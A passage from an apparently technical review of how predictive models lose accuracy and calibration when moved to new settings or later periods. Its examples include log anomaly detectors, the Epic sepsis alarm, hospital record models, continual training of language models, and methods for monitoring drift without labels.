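The method also depends on most traffic being harmless. If an attacker dominates the traffic to a service and to similar services, the attack becomes the largest cluster, which the method treats as normal. Services with few users may have no reliable centre. Fu and colleagues acknowledge both limits. In a month-long trial on a working network, attacks made up less than 0.0005% of 2.27 billion records, which is close to ideal for the method. Its recall was 1.0, counting only the attacks that the testers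 recorded.

The engineers could do something similar with the file model. On the second computer, most programs fetch a file before reading it, so a boundary built from that computer's log would accept the fetch and flag a program that skips it. But if a bug made most programs skip the fetch during the first week, the boundary would treat skipping it as normal.

### How quickly a predictor ages

A model can also become outdated gradually, without any single upgrade or move. Shen, Mariconti and colleagues studied this in *Tiresias* (2018), with a recurrent network that predicts the next security event on a machine. On a dataset of 3.4 billion events from a commercial intrusion prevention system, the network predicted the next event with a precision of up to 0.93. They found its accuracy reasonably stable over time, and added a monitor that triggers retraining when precision suddenly drops.

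The stability may partly reflect the fact that one company's product generated all the events, so their names came from a managed list, whereas any developer can reword a log message. The monitor can also check a next-event prediction as soon as the next event arrives, but a fault detector's output can be checked only when someone investigates. Until then, a rise in the fault detector's loss could mean either that the software has changed or that something has broken.

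### Designing a test for a changed environment

Before a move, the engineers can try out the detector on a past software update by training it on their own log from before the update and testing it on the log from after. The studies above suggest four rules for such a test.

The rolling tests on Blue Gene/L show how much the result depends on the cutoff. Splitting the data by time at several updates or dates would give a range of scores instead of a single one. Leaving a short gap on either side of each cutoff would also keep one long incident from appearing in both training and test data.

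Everything the detector uses should be frozen at the cutoff, including the template list, the word vectors and the alarm threshold as well as the network's weights. Otherwise the detector benefits from information about the future that it wouldn't have in use.

**Score familiar and unfamiliar inputs separately.** The engineers can sort the test sequences into exact repeats, new arrangements of known templates, and sequences with at least one new template. Suppose a detector catches 99%, 80% and 40% of the anomalies in these groups. Its overall recall then depends on the mix:

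| Mix of anomalies | Repeats | New arrangements | New templates | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 90% | 8% | 2% | 96.3% |
| After a large update | 30% | 20% | 50% | 65.7% |

The detector is the same in both rows. With separate scores, another team could estimate its recall from its own mix. The false alarm rate needs the same breakdown, because a detector that flags everything new will have perfect recall on new templates.

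**Researchers should state what target data the detector used.** Unlabelled templates raised the text-based XGBoost score from 0.676 to 0.796 within Blue Gene/L, and labels can help much more. Using such data is reasonable if engineers will have it in practice. Researchers should then adapt the detector on the earlier part of the post-update log and test it on the later part. Fu and colleagues build their boundaries partly from the same stretch of traffic that they score, so their results don't show how well a boundary from one week would work in the next.

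## Measured reliability across hospitals, time periods and populations

Hospital records allow a broader test of a model moved to a new setting than logs do, because they span many sites and years and include each patient's outcome. The studies measure how well a model ranks patients by risk, usually as AUROC, and how well it is calibrated. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% develop the outcome. Moving a model can worsen either its ranking or its calibration without affecting the other.

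### A sepsis alarm in everyday use

In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies record software to hospitals, released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. The first version was a logistic regression rather than a sequence model, but it is the best-known case of a medical predictor doing worse in use than in its developer's tests. According to *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026), Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, while an outside test on 38,455 hospital stays found 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools three outside studies with 922,754 cases and finds an AUROC of 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals.

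Part of even this modest score reflected the doctors' own judgment. The model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because someone already suspected an infection. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* cites another test in which the AUROC was 0.62 for all predictions made before the patient met the definition of sepsis. Excluding predictions made after the first sign of planned treatment lowered the AUROC to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

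The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, uses decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had tuned it first.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
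|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same hospitals, so the new one ranks patients better. Nobody knows how much of the gain comes from local tuning, because no hospital ran the new version without it.

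The thresholds differ far more than the AUROCs do. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, and the AUROC would not show this. The scores may be badly calibrated, or sepsis may be harder to recognise in Michigan's patients. Either way, a hospital has to choose its threshold from its own data.

### Later years at the same hospital

In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) built their own sepsis models from the records of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, the source of MIMIC-IV. Some models received inputs like Epic's, and others received only vital signs and age. They trained the models on data from 2008–2010 and tested them on later periods, except in the random split, which mixed patients from all years. The table gives AUROCs.

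| Inputs, model | Random split | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic-like, recurrent network | 0.787 | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Epic-like without diagnosis codes, recurrent network | 0.783 | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Epic-like, logistic regression | 0.724 | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Epic-like without diagnosis codes, logistic regression | 0.669 | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
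| Vital signs and age, recurrent network | 0.764 | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |

In October 2015 the hospital switched its diagnosis codes from the international list ICD-9 to its successor, ICD-10. Codes the network had never seen replaced the ones it had learned. In the random split, the diagnosis codes had added only 0.004 to the network's AUROC, but after the switch they caused most of the drop in performance. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* describes the same pattern, a slight decline over the years and then a sharp drop in October 2015.

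Logistic regression lost about 0.08 with or without the codes, so the code switch doesn't fully explain the drop. Doctors also took fewer microbiology samples early in a stay, and the average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 to 12 hours. The study's definition of sepsis depends on when doctors order those samples, so the outcome itself had changed.

Mapping old and new names to shared concepts limits how much a model's performance drops when measurements are renamed. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019) studied a hospital that replaced its record system, which gave every measurement a new name. Grouping the raw measurements by clinical concept kept the fall in AUROC to 0.06 for predicting death and 0.03 for predicting a long stay.

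Pretraining on sequences can also slow the decline. Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023), in *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, pretrained a transformer on Stanford records from 2009 to 2012, froze it and fitted a logistic regression for each outcome. They compared it with logistic regression on counts of medical codes. By 2017–2021, the AUROC for intensive care admission had fallen by 3.3% for the pretrained model and 8.0% for the count-based model. For readmission within 30 days, the pretrained model declined more, by 7.3% compared with 4.4%. The study's main averages, 3% for the pretrained model and 7% for the count-based model, cover only tasks with a clear decline and seem to exclude readmission.

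### Moving to another hospital

The largest recent comparison between hospitals covers 122,251 intensive care stays in three US health systems. Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, trained a next-event transformer at each system and used it to predict 12 outcomes, such as death or the need for a ventilator. Experts had already mapped the records to a common format, so unfamiliar codes were not the main obstacle. The table gives average AUROCs.

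| Model | Same health system | Another health system | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, five passes through the data | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.025 |
| Transformer, one pass | 0.787 | 0.768 | 0.019 |
| LightGBM (decision trees on event counts) | 0.793 | 0.715 | 0.079 |
| Logistic regression | 0.764 | 0.687 | 0.077 |

The transformer's advantage may be smaller than it looks, because Burkhart and colleagues appear to have fitted the last step, a logistic regression on the transformer's vectors, on each hospital's own labelled records. If so, when the models were moved to a new hospital, the transformer was fitted partly on that hospital's labels, unlike the decision trees.

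Results are less encouraging for models without local labels. *GLoC-EHR* (2026) reports that three models trained on MIMIC-IV lost about 0.1 in average AUROC when tested on Stanford's EHRSHOT records without retraining. The tasks and patients differ from those of Burkhart and colleagues, so the gap between 0.025 and 0.1 doesn't measure the value of local labels, but it suggests that they help.

Performance sometimes drops only slightly when many of a new hospital's codes are missing from a model's vocabulary. *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (2026) moved a model from the Toronto children's hospital to MIMIC, where 69.8% of events were outside its vocabulary. The frozen model still reached an average AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.842 for the best model trained on MIMIC. The Stanford model that Guo and colleagues moved to the same two hospitals also still worked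 despite many missing codes. Hospital records are repetitive, so the remaining events probably carry much of the same information.

A model can also transfer well between countries. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained Delphi-2M on the diagnoses of 402,799 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large health study. The model has only 2.2 million parameters and predicts whether a person's next event will be death or one of 1,256 diagnoses, and when it will happen. Its average AUC was 0.76 for volunteers it had not trained on, 0.69 for a later period and 0.67 for 1.93 million Danes.

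The later test left a gap of a year between the end of each person's history and the diagnoses to predict. This makes the task harder, so time alone does not explain the drop from 0.76 to 0.69. The Danish result is best compared with 0.69. It was only 0.02 lower, even though the Danish records had no information on weight, smoking or alcohol.

### Good ranking with wrong probabilities

Delphi-2M also shows that a model can rank people well and still give the wrong risks. Within the UK Biobank, it ranks the risk of death with an AUC of 0.97. But most volunteers joined between the ages of 40 and 70, and they had to be alive to join, so the data contain no deaths before recruitment. The model's yearly death rates therefore follow those of the volunteers rather than the British population. A health service that used them for national planning would underestimate deaths at those ages.

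Delphi-2M learned how the UK Biobank collected its data. About 93% of septicaemia diagnoses came from hospital records, which were not available for every volunteer and period. The model predicts septicaemia at eight times the usual rate for anyone whose history includes other hospital data. Some of the increase reflects real illness, but Shmatko and colleagues think some of it is an artefact of the missing records.

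A more direct measurement comes from a model that predicts which patients with mild memory problems will develop Alzheimer's disease. *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026) applied it to patients who had joined the same research programme years later. The share who developed the disease differed by 32.8 percentage points between the two groups. The AUC held up, but the calibration slope rose from 1.23 to 2.06. This slope is b in the equation

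logit(actual risk) = a + b × logit(predicted risk), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

With perfect calibration, the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1. If a is 0 and b is 2.06, patients with a predicted risk of 70% have an actual risk of about 85%, and patients with a predicted risk of 30% have an actual risk of about 15%. The paper calls such predictions overconfident, but a slope above 1 normally means they are underconfident, meaning not extreme enough.

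Platt scaling, which fits a and b on labelled patients from the new group, brought the slope close enough to 1 that the test no longer detected an error. A more flexible correction overfitted the 205 available patients and lowered the slope to 0.14.

The pretrained models of Guo, Steinberg and colleagues usually ranked patients from later periods better than the count-based models did, but their calibration was mixed and sometimes worse.

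### Special methods against ordinary training

Researchers have designed many training methods to prevent these losses. Distributionally robust optimisation trains the model to do well on whichever hospital, year or group it currently handles worst. Invariant risk minimisation trains the model to rely on features that have the same relation to the outcome everywhere.

Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues tested training methods designed for changed environments in WILDS (2021), a collection of ten datasets with real shifts between training and test data. In one dataset, a language model completes computer code. With ordinary training, its accuracy on method and class names fell from 75.4% on familiar software projects to 67.9% on new ones, and the specialised methods scored below 67.9% on the new projects. On images of tumour tissue, accuracy with ordinary training fell from 93.2% at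 familiar hospitals to 70.3% at a new one. The specialised methods did not reliably close these gaps.

*Wild-Time* (2022) ran the same test across time, with much the same result. Performance was about 20% lower on average on later data, and none of the 13 methods closed the gap. Performance on hospital records declined steadily with time. But models did better on school yearbook photographs from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s, which were closer in time to the training data, so a model's age is only a rough guide to its accuracy. In medicine, Guo, Steinberg and colleagues summarise earlier work on such methods, including *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, as showing "little to no success".

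Using some data from the new period helps more. *Seq-to-Final* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2024) compared 16 methods on sequences of changing images. Training on all the old data together and then fine-tuning on the newest often worked well, and methods that used the order of the changes gave no further benefit. These were small image tasks, so the result may not carry over to event sequences.

More varied training data helps little at a hospital that already has plenty of its own. When Burkhart and colleagues trained on all three health systems together, the transformer's AUROC rose only from 0.810 to 0.816. The pooled models helped most where local data were scarce, and local training became competitive with them after a few thousand patients.

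### Language models and newer text

Since WILDS and Wild-Time, researchers have shifted their attention from one-off robustness methods to updating large pretrained models. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) measured how language models become outdated, using 114 monthly collections of web pages from 2013 to 2024. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on the months in order and tested every version on past, current and future months. The table gives the loss in nats per token relative to a model trained on all the months together. Values can be negative because that model was trained on only half as many tokens as the updated ones.

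| Method | Training tokens | Past months | Current month | Future months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| EWC | 440 billion | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.152 |
| Half new data, half replay | 440 billion | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Retraining from scratch about every two years | 1,160 billion | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Replay removed most of the forgetting and performed nearly as well as repeated retraining with less than half the compute. EWC, which penalizes changes to important weights, removed only about a third of the forgetting. No method improved performance much on future months. An extra loss of 0.145 nats means the model gives the right token about 13% less probability, as a geometric mean, than a model trained on those months.

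The right amount of replay depends on how fast the subject changes. Li and colleagues also tried dividing each update equally among all the months so far. On documentation for NumPy, an old and stable programming library, this lowered the loss on future versions from 0.065 to 0.041. On PyTorch, a younger library, it raised the loss from 0.175 to 0.238, because much of the replayed text was older than the library. All these tests measure loss. Li and colleagues found accuracy too noisy to be useful at this scale, so the table can't show how many more wrong answers a user would get from an old model.

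### When accuracy before and after a shift lies on a line

John Miller, Rohan Taori and colleagues reported a useful regularity in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). They plotted the accuracy of many image classifiers on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data. For many shifts the points lay close to a straight line, after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%:

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy)

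Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. Suppose one model scores 90% on familiar data and 70% on shifted data, and another scores 95% and 78%. If we apply Φ⁻¹ to each score, the line through the two resulting points has a slope of 0.68. A new model that scores 98% on familiar data should then score about 85% on shifted data, and this prediction requires no new labels. The line also gives a fair test of a robustness method, which has to raise a model's accuracy on shifted data above what the line predicts from its accuracy on familiar data.

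Fitting the line takes some labelled target data. In *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), Christina Baek and colleagues avoided this by measuring how often pairs of neural networks give the same answer, which needs no labels. When the networks' accuracies on familiar and shifted data fall on a line, their agreement rates usually fall on a line with almost the same slope and intercept. Engineers can therefore fit the line to agreement rates and use it to estimate a network's accuracy on shifted data from its accuracy on familiar data.

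Performance on familiar data does not always predict performance on shifted data. Miller and colleagues found only a weak relation between the two for the tumour images in WILDS and for some artificial image distortions. Damien Teney and colleagues later found real datasets on which models that did better on familiar data did worse on shifted data.

The sepsis models of Yang and colleagues behaved that way too. Of the five models, the recurrent network with Epic-like inputs had the highest AUROC in 2008–2010 (0.729) and the lowest in 2017–2019 (0.525). Five models are too few to establish a trend, and AUROC isn't accuracy. But the network seems to have fallen from first to last because it relied on diagnosis codes that the others used less or not at all, and performance before and after a shift can follow a line only if the shift affects all the models in a similar way. Among the log detectors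 in the previous section, those with the highest scores on a random split were also not the best on later data.

### Frontier models on easy questions

The largest current models have seen so much text that it is hard to find material that is clearly new to them. Slightly rewording a question is a simpler test. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. They asked each model each question six times and estimated how often it would be right on a single try, on four tries in a row, and on four tries in a row at every question in a group.

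| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | Four tries at all four questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |

The top five averaged 85.8% on the strictest measure. Some decline is expected because 16 answers in a row must be right. If each of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers had an independent 2.2% chance of being wrong, it would answer all 16 correctly only 70% of the time. It scored 92.4% because its errors are concentrated on a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time.

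Among the 12 best models, 61 to 85% of the groups with any error had an error on only one of the four questions, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the model will handle a slightly different version of the question. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model either accepted a false premise or answered a familiar question instead of the one asked, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. The file model makes a similar mistake when it predicts a read after every open.

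These rates don't show how often the models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, including the variants. Of people's individual answers to the original question in each group, 90.8% were correct. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images, so a model that handles only text should do better. The test also measures consistency across similar questions, not performance in a new environment.

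### What monitoring can detect without labels

Hospitals usually learn patient outcomes late, so they would like to detect problems with a model from the records alone. Some changes are easy to see. Counting unfamiliar codes would have revealed the switch to ICD-10 immediately, and comparing ages, test results or event frequencies can reveal a different mix of patients.

If only the mix has changed, reweighting the training data can help. Each training patient x gets the weight

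w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

so if patients over 80 make up 10% of the old records and 30% of the new ones, each of them counts three times. *More Generalizable Models For Sepsis Detection Under Covariate Shift* (2021) tested this correction and found that it could not repair the loss when the relation between the records and the outcome had changed.

A drop in a model's confidence can also signal a drop in accuracy. Saurabh Garg and colleagues (2022) used confidence to estimate accuracy on new data. If a model is 90% accurate on familiar data, they find the confidence level that 90% of its predictions on that data exceed. If only 75% of its predictions on new data exceed that level, they estimate its accuracy there at 75%. The method assumes that the relation between confidence and errors stays the same. Models for health records can break that assumption. Avati (2021) points out in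 *BEDS-Bench* that they may be highly confident and wrong on unfamiliar patients. For instance, a network that can't read new diagnosis codes may treat a chronically ill patient as healthy and make a wrong prediction with high confidence.

None of these checks can detect a change in how inputs relate to outcomes if the inputs stay the same. They would give the same results at two hospitals with identical input records, even if 30% of feverish patients had sepsis at one and 5% at the other.

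In practice the inputs often change as well, which signals a possible problem but doesn't identify it. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its Epic sepsis model because of false alarms during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Defining Replicability of Prediction Rules* (2023) explains that fever was related to sepsis differently in COVID patients than in the patients the model had trained on. The number of alerts rose, but the hospital could tell only from patients' outcomes whether the model was failing or more patients had sepsis.

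Even a modest number of outcomes can reveal bad calibration. If a model predicts an average risk of 4% for 1,000 patients, about 40 of them should develop the outcome, give or take 6 by chance. If only 20 do, the predicted risks are almost certainly too high. But 20 cases are far too few to detect a small fall in AUROC.

The recorded outcomes can also be misleading. In the study by Wong and colleagues, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders and then be scored as correct because of them. Sepsis rates did not change when the four health systems installed the new version, which is some evidence against this effect, but the old version had already been sending alerts at all four.
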